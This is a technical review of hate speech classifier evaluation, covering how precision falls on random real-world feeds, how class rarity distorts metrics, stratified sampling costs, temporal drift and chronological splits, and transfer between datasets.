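These figures depend on the definition of hate speech. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled a larger sample from the same day under Twitter's own policy, which protected groups defined by traits such as race, religion and gender. They found an average prevalence of 0.29% across the eight languages.

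HateDay tested publicly available classifiers on the random tweets, on a 10% sample of the existing academic datasets for each language or country, and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses. Average precision across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. A random ranking would have scored about 0.7% on the random tweets, so the classifiers still did much better than chance.

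The table below gives average precision by language for whichever open-source model scored highest on HateDay and for Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic language. The Perspective results are based on its score for attacks on identity.

| Language | Open-source, academic data | Open-source, HateDay | Perspective, academic data | Perspective, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8% | 5.8% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
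| English | 38.2% | 9.0% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 35.7% | 16.0% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 90.2% | 3.5% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 18.7% | 3.1% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 54.9% | 11.6% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 32.1% | 1.9% | 31.4% | 6.5% |

Perspective does not officially support Turkish. Elsewhere, the paper gives Perspective's English academic score as 52.9%. On HateDay, the best model for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The best scores by country were 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya.

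The researchers also tested two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, without training them for the task. Neither exceeded 8% on HateDay in any language, but the scoring method may have put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That score can take only four values, so it ranks tweets coarsely.

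### Offensive posts and unfamiliar targets

Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets, which share swear words and insults with hate speech. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest. In the samples for Arabic, English, Portuguese, the United States and Kenya, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to criticise it, and replies that might have been hateful but could not be judged without the rest of the conversation.

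The classifiers also missed many hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1% and found that attacks on political groups were overrepresented among them in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries.

The researchers then measured how closely the targets covered by academic datasets matched the targets of hateful tweets in each sample. Models did better where the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that collecting more data about the same targets would help less than collecting data about the missing ones, but there were only 12 samples. India, where the match was relatively good, also had the highest prevalence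 of hateful tweets, which tends to raise average precision by itself.

No threshold gave both a precision and a recall above 50% in any sample, so the team concluded that classifiers should not remove posts on their own. They considered having people review whatever a classifier flagged. The share of all posts to review is

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

For the live feed in the earlier example, that is 0.80 × 0.007 / 0.10, or about 5.5% of posts. On HateDay, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20–40% of hateful ones in most samples. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English.

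The 2026 study reached a more optimistic conclusion about human review. It ranked tweets by early engagement as well as by score, so reviewers saw the most widely shared ones first. It estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

### NaijaHate

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared a random split with random tweets more directly. The researchers collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria. They built a training set of about 4,000 tweets, roughly 28% of them hateful, partly by keyword search and partly by repeatedly labelling tweets that a classifier scored highly. They also labelled 30,000 random tweets, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful. By comparison, they give a prevalence of 31% for English hate speech datasets.

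The same team labelled both sets under the same guidelines, so different labelling rules cannot explain a difference in scores. The best models had an average precision of about 83% on held-out tweets from a random split of the training set, but only 34% on the random tweets. They reached about 90% on a separate set of tweets that the models had scored highly, half of which were hateful. Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of random tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing 10% would catch 76%.

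### How much of the drop is due to rarity

Average precision falls as hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier separates them from other posts as well as before. These results therefore don't necessarily mean that classifiers rank posts much less well on real feeds. The precision-recall curve changes with the class ratio, but the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, does not (*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, 2020).

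How much of the drop is due to rarity cannot be determined from the two average precision scores alone. One NaijaHate model has an average precision of 83.6% on held-out tweets, at a prevalence of 28%. If it separated the two classes equally well at a prevalence of 0.16%, its average precision could be anywhere from about 2% to about 78%. It would be near 78% if the model ranked most hateful tweets above every harmless one and the rest at the bottom, and near 2% if harmless tweets were mixed evenly among the hateful ones throughout the ranking. The observed 34% is well inside this range, so rarity alone could account for the whole drop, though it need not.

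Comparing models on the same test set gives better evidence, because the prevalence of hate speech is then the same for all of them and can't explain differences in their scores. In the NaijaHate study, researchers trained one language model, XLM-T, on different datasets. The version trained on HateXplain, a dataset of posts in American English, had an average precision of 84.2% on held-out data from that dataset, and the version trained on NaijaHate had 79.0% on its own held-out data. On the random Nigerian tweets, the HateXplain version scored 0.6% and the NaijaHate version 22.5%. The HateXplain version gave very high scores to tweets containing a common Hausa greeting, because one word in the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English.

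The Spanish results on HateDay also suggest that random tweets differ from academic data in more than how common hate speech is. On academic data, the open-source model RoBERTuito scored 72.6% and Perspective scored 50.9%. On the random tweets, RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective scored 34.1%. Such a large reversal is more likely to have happened because RoBERTuito had learned patterns specific to academic datasets than because of rarity alone. Rarity alone could reverse the order if Perspective were better at ranking the tweets rated most likely to be hateful and RoBERTuito were better lower down the ranking.

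Leakage may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers built their academic test sets by combining existing datasets, so the test sets probably included posts that some of the open-source models had been trained on. The Nigerian set, for example, included NaijaHate, which the Nigerian model was also trained on. Any overlap would raise a model's score on the academic test set and make the drop look larger.

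In the French results, by contrast, Perspective's average precision barely changed, from 40.1% on academic data to 37.7% on random tweets. If hateful posts were much more common in the academic data, as they usually are, Perspective must have separated hateful from non-hateful posts better on the random tweets. This is plausible, because most random tweets are nothing like hate speech.

Both rarity and worse ranking therefore affect the scores, in proportions that vary by model and language. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the non-hateful posts in an academic dataset more weight until the weighted prevalence is 0.7%, then recalculating average precision. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the posts, the labels or leakage. The distinction matters for improving a classifier because better training data can improve its ranking but can't make hateful posts more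 common. Low precision wastes just as much of a moderator's reviewing time whatever the cause.

### Limits of the evidence

HateDay covers text posts on one platform on one day in 2022, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 study tested a newer language model, GPT-5.1, on tweets from the same day and found that it achieved high recall only with very low precision. This makes it less likely that the low scores were limited to older models, but it does not show how classifiers perform on other platforms or in other years.

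The samples also contain few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample has only 31, and the 95% confidence interval for Perspective's score there is 9.1% ± 6.1 points. Differences between countries are therefore less certain than the overall drop.

Labelling errors matter more when a class is rare. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful and annotators wrongly mark 0.3% of the others as hateful, about half of the tweets labelled hateful will be mislabelled. In the 2026 study, the lead author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful, which would remove many of these errors. This check would not recover hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

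### The cost of a representative test

A small test may contain almost no hateful posts. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports 97.7% accuracy for a classifier tested on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky. Only three of the posts were hateful, and the classifier found one of them. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

With 100 hateful posts, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Finding 100 hateful posts by random sampling requires, on average, about 14,300 posts at HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%, 34,500 at 0.29% and 62,500 at NaijaHate's 0.16%. With three annotators per post, labelling 62,500 posts takes 187,500 judgements.

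Stratified sampling can reduce this number. The developer runs a classifier on a large random collection of posts, groups them by score, and labels a larger share of the high-scoring groups. The developer then weights each labelled post by the number of posts it represents. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

Take a million random posts, of which 0.29%, or 2,900, are hateful. The top 32,000 by score contain about 1,450 of these, and the other 968,000 contain the rest. The developer labels 2,000 random posts from the top group and 6,000 from the rest:

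| | Top 3.2% of scores | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the group | 32,000 | 968,000 |
| Posts labelled | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Hateful posts found, on average | 91 | 9 |
| Weight of each labelled post | 16 | 161 |

This finds about 100 hateful posts with 8,000 labels instead of 34,500. Weighting 91 of those posts by 16 and the other 9 by 161 gives a total of about 2,900, which restores the true proportions. The weights work even if the classifier is poor, as long as every post has some chance of selection.

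Stratified sampling saves the most labels when measuring precision. If the classifier flags the top 3.2% of posts, the 2,000 labels from that group give an estimated precision of about 4.5%, plus or minus one percentage point. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on how many hateful posts the classifier missed, and the estimate for half of all the hate speech is based on only nine labelled posts. For prevalence, 8,000 stratified labels are only slightly better than 8,000 random ones. The standard error is about 17% of the true value instead of 21%. A classifier that put more of the hateful posts in the top group would improve all of these estimates.

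Leaving out the low-scoring posts would make the test cheaper still, but no weights could then correct for the hate speech among them. Rahman and colleagues' dataset has this limitation because they labelled only tweets that scored above a threshold. They designed it to cover more kinds of hate speech at a reasonable cost, and it does, but it cannot be used to measure how a classifier would perform on a whole feed.

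### Error rates reported by platforms

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports that include, according to the European Commission, the accuracy and error rate of their automated content moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common template. The scores are for moderation in general, not hate speech alone. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, while YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content but a recall of only 0.15%. These scores mean little without details of the samples behind them, which the comparison does not give. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication,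 gives the same figure for the share of TikTok's automated decisions that later checks confirmed as correct. If those checks covered only posts that TikTok had already acted on, they could measure precision but not recall, which requires a sample of the posts that the system left alone.

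## Language, topics and norms change over time

Even a large random sample of live posts, such as HateDay, represents only the period it comes from. A deployed classifier labels posts written after its training data, whereas a random split draws the training and test posts from the same period.

### How time produces each kind of shift

News events bring new subjects and new targets, and the resulting change is usually a covariate shift. *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly samples of Italian tweets about immigration with older tweets on the same theme. In November and December 2018, the distinctive words included the name of a United Nations migration pact. In January 2019, they concerned the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into port. The leading topics rarely lasted from one month to the next.

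Some old words also become insults. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that came to be used as a political insult. In training data collected before the change, the word would mostly have appeared in posts about food. The post "another gammon" could once have captioned a photo of dinner and might now be an attack on someone, which makes this a concept shift. The word can also produce a covariate shift, because posts in which it only makes sense as an insult are a new kind of text.

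Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, narrowed more than 20,000 candidates to 19 English words that gained a derogatory sense while keeping a harmless one, including "snowflake", "karen" and "ratchet". A filter that blocked these words would also block their harmless uses. All 19 moved from harmless to derogatory, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their older sources, newspapers that seldom printed insults. Slurs reclaimed by the group they target move in the opposite direction, but the lexicon contains none.

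Norms can change while the language stays the same. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) points out that new regulations may take effect, or a newspaper's managers may decide to reject fewer comments. Individual annotators' judgements of abusive language can also shift between labelling sessions, according to research cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

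The share of hateful posts changes too. In the Italian samples, it fell from 32.5% in September 2018 to 8.6% in February 2019. Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators became less consistent as the tweets grew less like the examples in their guidelines. If so, part of the drop is a concept shift rather than a label shift.

### The stratified chronological split

A chronological split trains on older examples and tests on newer ones. The simplest version cuts the dataset at one date, but the share of abusive posts may then differ on either side, which changes the score by itself. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, used a stratified version to study rumour detection, and Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied it to abusive posts:

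1. Separate the abusive posts from the others.
2. Sort each group by date.
3. Within each group, assign the earliest 70% to training, the next 15% to validation (used to decide when to stop training) and the latest 15% to testing.
4. Merge the two training parts, the two validation parts and the two test parts.

If a dataset has 3,000 abusive posts and 7,000 others, the training set would have 2,100 abusive posts and 4,900 others, and the test set would have 450 abusive posts and 1,050 others, making both 30% abusive. The comparison is a random split with the same set sizes and the same share of abusive posts, so neither a label shift nor a smaller training set can explain a difference in scores.

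The two splits still test on different posts, which may differ in difficulty, author and topic. Each class also has its own cut-off dates, so an abusive training post can be newer than a harmless test post. In two of the four rumour datasets that Mu and colleagues studied, the rumours and the other posts came from entirely separate periods, so a single cut-off date was impossible.

A chronological split also reduces leakage, because people tend to post near-copies of a message within a short time. In one of the rumour datasets, 23% of test posts closely resembled a training post after a random split, compared with 2% after a chronological one. Part of a drop in score may therefore come from losing these near-copies rather than from changes in language.

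### Five datasets in four languages

Jin and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on five datasets, named here after their creators. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the English posts and versions of BERT on posts in other languages, and averaged the results of five runs. For the results for each class, they used a different English model, a RoBERTa that earlier researchers had trained on 11 datasets of hate and toxicity. The recall figures below for the two English datasets come from that model.

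| Dataset | Period | Macro F1, random | Macro F1, chronological | Recall on abusive posts, random | Recall on abusive posts, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3% | 66.3% | 84.0% | 40.2% |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9% | 65.1% | 50.4% | 31.4% |
| Pereira-Kohatsu (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4% | 72.7% | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
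| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5% | 76.8% | 64.2% | 74.8% |

Macro F1 fell by 17 and 10 points on two datasets that span more than two years, and by less than a point on the two that span less than a year. The Chinese dataset is an exception, with a drop of only 0.7 points over eight years. Jin and colleagues suggest that the collection method matters. The Chinese dataset's creators searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", which probably bring up similar arguments every year, while one of Waseem and Hovy's search terms was a television show.

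General search terms can't be the whole explanation, because the Italian dataset also used neutral keywords for the groups it covered, and macro F1 still fell by 10 points. The Chinese dataset also differs in language and platform, and it covers only sexism. Five datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

Macro F1 can also stay stable while a classifier's behaviour changes. On the Spanish data, the classifier found 55% of the abusive posts after a random split but 42% after a chronological one. Its precision on abusive posts rose from 66% to 84%, which kept macro F1 nearly level. A platform that wanted to catch most abuse would have noticed the difference, although lowering the threshold might have recovered some of the missed posts. Recall on abusive posts fell in every dataset except the Chinese one, where it rose and precision fell.

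Later posts are not always harder to classify. Logistic regression, a simple word-counting model, scored slightly over a point higher on the later posts in both the Founta and Spanish data. Differences of about a point in either direction probably mean little.

### The drop on the Waseem and Hovy data

Jin and colleagues checked whether the 17-point drop occurred because the later tweets were harder to classify. They tested OpenAssistant, a general-purpose language model, without training it on the dataset. It scored 64.3% on the random test set and 71.5% on the later tweets. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the later tweets were no harder. They may have been easier, because 8.4% of them contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random test set. The trained models probably did worse on the later tweets because training on older tweets had not prepared them well.

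Much of the difference between the older and later tweets was in topic. In the later tweets, the words most correlated with abuse were "kat" (0.55) and "#mkr" (0.46), both from the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. In the older tweets, used for training, the most correlated word was "sexist" (0.16), and none of the top ten came from the show. The trained model tended to label attacks on contestants harmless unless they included a word such as "girls". Annotators who knew the show could label the same attacks sexist.

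The researchers then removed topic words from the data. For the RoBERTa model with earlier hate speech training, this narrowed the gap between the two splits from 12.9 to 9.7 points, because the random-split score fell more (from 87.6% to 81.8%) than the chronological score (from 74.7% to 72.1%). Removing the words made the random test a more realistic measure of performance on later tweets but did not improve that performance.

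Who wrote the tweets may matter as much as their topics. A few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets, and a split by date could accidentally divide those accounts between the training and test sets. Jin and colleagues did not control for this, which would require varying the dates while keeping the mix of authors the same.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested every model on the same tweets, so the comparison was not affected by differences in test difficulty. Their copy of the dataset had 4,372 tweets. They used the latest third for testing, all of it from 4 to 14 March 2015. They trained ten language models either on earlier tweets only or on equally large samples in which roughly 30% of the tweets came from those 11 days. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower on average when the models were trained only on earlier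 tweets. The mixed samples also contained a larger share of hateful tweets. When the researchers equalised the shares, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

The earliest tweet in that copy is from 2013, but most date from the first quarter of 2015. The split therefore separates many tweets by only weeks, which makes the dataset's long time span a less convincing explanation for its large drop. A moderation system would also face sudden new topics, so the drop is relevant to real use. But it doesn't give a yearly rate of decline, because it depends heavily on one television show and possibly on a handful of accounts.

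### Newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison with 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6%. The researchers discarded enough accepted comments to balance the classes, then tried to predict the moderators' decisions.

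One experiment compared two classifiers trained on equal numbers of comments. One was trained only on comments from before the last eight months of the data, and the other on a random sample from the whole period. About a third of the random sample came from the last eight months. Both classifiers were tested on the same comments from those months, none of which were in either training set. The classifier trained on some recent comments had an F1 of 63.2%, and the other had 59.0%.

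| Month of the test comments | Some recent training data | Older training data only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| January 2020 | 65.1% | 64.1% |
| March 2020 | 64.2% | 52.5% |
| June 2020 | 57.2% | 47.3% |

The gap averaged about 4 points from November to February and about 10 from March to June, when COVID-19 dominated the comments. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April, and the older training data did not contain it. A change in the moderators' standards could also have widened the gap, because the labels came from their decisions.

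The first classifier's score also fell by 12 points over the eight months, even though it had been trained on some comments from the same period. Looking only at the second classifier's 18-point fall would therefore exaggerate the effect of its outdated training data. Some of the fall was probably because the later comments were harder to classify, although most of the first classifier's training data was also old.

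In another experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 31 points when the test block was later than the training block, but by little or nothing when it was earlier. They suggest that the vocabulary of news accumulates, since later comments still refer to older stories. Random splits let a classifier learn from later posts before it is tested on earlier ones, which is another reason to expect them to overstate its performance.

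### Recent data against more data

When training data is out of date, developers can collect newer data, but labelling it costs money. Florio and colleagues tested how much newer data they would need for Contro l'odio, a website that monitors hatred of immigrants on Italian Twitter. They compared a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, with AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets. The table gives macro F1 for both on 2,000 tweets from February 2019.

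| Training data | Number of tweets | AlBERTo | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 11,009 | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| January 2019 | 2,000 | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| September 2018 to January 2019 | 9,991 | 67.9% | 62.4% |
| Both the 2015–2017 and the September to January tweets | 21,000 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Two thousand tweets from the previous month were more useful training data than 11,009 older ones. Using five recent months instead of one raised the SVM's score by 3 points but AlBERTo's by less than 1. Adding the 2015–2017 tweets to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's score in four of the five months tested and had mixed effects on the SVM.

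Some of the benefit of training on the newer tweets may have come from their length and class balance rather than their recency. Twitter's interface had cut the older tweets off at 140 characters, so they averaged 24 words, compared with 38 in the test sets. The share of hateful tweets was also similar in January and February (9.8% and 8.6%), but about 22% in the older set.

Later papers often cite a different result from this study, the fall in AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets from 55.7% in September to 33.0% in February when it was trained on the 2015–2017 data. Justen and colleagues say this loss would severely cripple the model in practice. But hateful tweets were also much rarer in February. In September, AlBERTo had a recall of 53.5% and a precision of 60.0%, which means it flagged about 17% of the tweets that were not hateful. If its recall and this false-positive rate had stayed the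 same, the lower prevalence in February alone would have reduced F1 to about 32%.

Rarity is thus enough to explain the entire fall. By February, AlBERTo's recall had risen to 70.7% and its false positive rate to about 24%. This problem does not affect comparisons between training sets within the same month, so the evidence for using recent data still stands.

### A decade of Persian tweets

Few hate speech datasets cover enough years to measure slow change. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, labelled 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. For each year, they chose half at random and half evenly across the range of scores from an existing classifier, without relying on keywords. They then tested several models, including some based on the language model LLaMA-3:

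| Model | F1 on 2013 tweets | F1 on 2022 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 trained on another dataset, from 2020–2023 | 57.9% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA-3 trained on tweets from the same year | 41.4% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-3 trained on tweets from all ten years | 64.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5, not trained on the dataset | 59.9% | 90.6% |

The 30-point loss over a decade in the top row may not be due to time alone, because every model did much worse on the 2013 tweets, including the one trained only on tweets from that year. The early tweets seem to be harder to classify. They had a more varied vocabulary, and hateful tweets were rarer, which tends to lower F1.

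The model trained on all ten years gives a better baseline. Compared with it, the model trained on the 2020–2023 dataset scored about 8 points lower on average for 2013–2017, but less than 1 point lower for 2018–2022. Eight points is a more plausible estimate of the loss caused by distance in time, though each yearly test set has only about 200 tweets. The experiment also trained on recent data and tested on older tweets, rather than the reverse. If the German result holds for Persian, the loss on future tweets could be larger.

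### Yearly scores and benchmark rankings

Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked whether models that do well on standard hate speech benchmarks also cope with changing language. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, without training them on the test datasets. In one experiment, they calculated F1 separately for each year from 2017 to 2022 on English Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset. Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 76% to 60%. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations of words and miss newer ones.

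A change in prevalence could produce the same pattern, and the results contain a clue that it did. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it never flagged anything. The F1 of such a model on the other class depends only on s, the share of posts that are not hateful:

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

This model's F1 rose from 67% in 2017 to 83% in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 recall and false positive rate as that share fell, its F1 on hateful posts would have been about 63% in 2022. Its actual F1 was 60%, so changes in language or in the difficulty of the posts can explain only a small part of the fall in its score.

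The other experiment isolates the effect of new vocabulary more directly. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaced one word with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. The new words are mostly everyday ones, so the test provides little evidence about new slurs. Familiar synonyms might also change some verdicts, but the experiment did not test this.

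The researchers then ranked the models on four standard benchmarks and compared each ranking with those from the two experiments. Seven of the eight rank correlations were negative, ranging from −0.07 to −0.31, and the eighth was 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results do not show that models with better benchmark scores do worse on changing language. They do count against a strong positive relationship with the yearly Reddit scores, where the upper ends of the four intervals are between 0.11 and 0.24. For the sentence pairs, the highest upper end is 0.53, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible.

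Even a weak relationship with the Reddit scores may not be due to time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models by their average F1 over the six years, so a model that was mediocre every year would rank below one that started high and declined. The average measures how well a model does on Singapore Reddit posts, which differ from the benchmarks in place, platform and labelling as well as date. Ranking models by their change in score, with prevalence held constant, would come closer to measuring how well they handle changes in language.

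## Testing on a different dataset

A chronological split takes its training and test posts from one dataset, so both were collected with the same search terms and labelled by the same rules. To vary the search terms and rules too, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, usually built by a different team. Yin and Zubiaga list several names for this method, including cross-dataset testing, cross-application and cross-domain classification. Patterns specific to one dataset, such as the topics and authors that predict hate in the Waseem and Hovy tweets, are unlikely to help the classifier on another.

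Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses several datasets at once. Researchers train on all of them except one, test on that one, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set. With K datasets D₁, …, D_K and a metric M such as accuracy, the score for dataset D_i is

LODO_i = M( classifier trained on the other K − 1 datasets, tested on D_i )

With six datasets, training on each one and testing on each of the others gives 30 scores and shows which datasets transfer to which. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth gives only six scores, but it is closer to practice, because a developer would normally train on all the labelled data available.

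### Transfer between six datasets

Wiegand and colleagues trained the simple classifier from their random-split experiments on each of their six datasets of abusive posts and tested it on each of the others. The table gives F1 in percent. The italic scores on the diagonal come from cross-validation within one dataset.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
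| Kaggle | *88.2* | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | *87.3* | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | *83.3* | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | *71.8* | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | *80.5* | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | *70.4* |

Models trained on one of the first three datasets, which began with broad samples, and tested on another score 77% on average. A model trained on Kaggle or Founta loses only 2 to 4 points when tested on the other, even though Kaggle consists of Wikipedia comments and Founta of tweets. Among the last three datasets, which were built around chosen topics or search terms, the average is 58%.

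Dataset size does not explain the pattern. The Razavi dataset has only 1,525 posts, about a tenth as many as the Waseem and Hovy dataset, but it transfers much better to Kaggle and Founta. The kind of abuse may matter as much as the sampling. Abuse in the Razavi, Kaggle and Founta datasets is more often explicit, so a classifier that learned little more than a list of insults would do well on all three. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found a similar pattern in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. Their classifier, trained on toxic Wikipedia comments, caught 94% of the abusive tweets in the Founta data, but they judged its training data poorly suited to detecting sexist or racist tweets.

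A drop in this table can be measured along a row or down a column. Along a row, the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data falls from 80.5% on its own dataset to 55.2% on Kumar, a loss of 25 points. But the Kumar posts are harder, since even a classifier trained on them scores 70.4%. So 15 of the 25 points come from training on a different dataset, and the other 10 come from the difference in difficulty. Comparisons down a column aren't affected by this difference because every classifier in a column is tested on the same dataset.

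Newer models transfer better, though unevenly. Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 in one study of four datasets, while some earlier neural networks lost more than 30 points in other studies. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several current detectors on four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 85.3% on one benchmark and 55.5% on another.

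### A low score can come from the threshold

Arango and colleagues took the two neural models they had corrected for leakage, trained them on the whole Waseem and Hovy dataset, and tested them on HatEval, a set of 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition, 42% of which are hateful. Both models had an F1 of about 21% on hateful tweets, while a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 59%.

The researchers repeated the test after training on their repaired dataset, which limits the number of tweets per user and adds hateful tweets from the Davidson data.

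| Result on HatEval | Badjatiya model, original data | Badjatiya model, repaired data | Agrawal model, original data | Agrawal model, repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, hateful | 69.1% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 48.4% |
| Recall, hateful | 12.5% | 64.4% | 13.2% | 87.3% |
| F1, hateful | 21.1% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 62.3% |
| F1, not hateful | 73.9% | 50.4% | 72.9% | 45.9% |
| Average recall over both classes | 54.2% | 53.4% | 53.3% | 59.9% |

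Most of the rise in F1 came from the retrained models flagging far more tweets, about 60% and 76% of the test set. Average recall over the two classes is a useful check, because random guessing scores 50% on it however many tweets it flags. By this measure, the first model did not improve and the second gained about 7 points. Arango and colleagues present the rise in F1 as evidence that a better mix of users helps models generalise, but lowering the original models' thresholds might also have achieved most of it.

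The share of hateful posts can distort comparisons in the same way. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes one precaution, resampling every dataset to 30% hateful posts before testing transfer between them.

### Combining datasets

If no single dataset covers enough kinds of hate speech, training on many might help. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) collected 13 datasets, kept only the English tweets, removed near-duplicates and converted the labels to "hate" and "not hate". They trained four language models on each dataset separately and on all of them together. One dataset contained only hateful tweets, so they used it in the combined training set but not as a separate test set.

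No single dataset was the best training set for every model. Transfer was poor even between two datasets about sexism, with one model scoring 87% on the first and 52% on the second. The table gives macro F1 for the best single training set and the combined training set, as an average over the 12 test sets and on 171 newly collected tweets.

| Model | Single, 12 test sets | Combined, 12 test sets | Single, new tweets | Combined, new tweets |
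|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| TimeLMs | 61.0% | 70.7% | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 69.7% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| BERT | 57.2% | 67.9% | 50.7% | 50.7% |

Combining the datasets raised the average by 10 to 12 points, but this gain does not measure performance on unfamiliar data. The combined training set includes the training part of every dataset in the average, so each test resembles an ordinary held-out test. Leaving each dataset out of training before testing on it would have avoided this problem. On the new tweets, which come from no existing dataset, the gain was between 0 and 4 points. Only 20 of those tweets are hateful and one person labelled them all, so this smaller gain is uncertain.

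Improvement on one unusual dataset also accounts for a large part of the average gain, between 2 and 5 points. The dataset concerns prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, and 97% of its test tweets are hateful. Labelling every test tweet hateful gives a macro F1 of 49%, but the best single-dataset models scored 10% to 20%.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados also drew samples from the combined data that were the same size as the best single dataset and had equal numbers of hateful and other tweets. Models trained on these samples beat models trained on the single dataset by 3 to 10 points on average, so variety helped even without extra data. On the new tweets, they did better than models trained on the full combined set, which suggests that class balance matters too.

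### Datasets define hate differently

The main objection to cross-dataset testing is that the second dataset may use different labelling rules. If it does, a drop in score can reflect both the model's failure to recognise hate in unfamiliar posts and a different definition of hate in the new labels.

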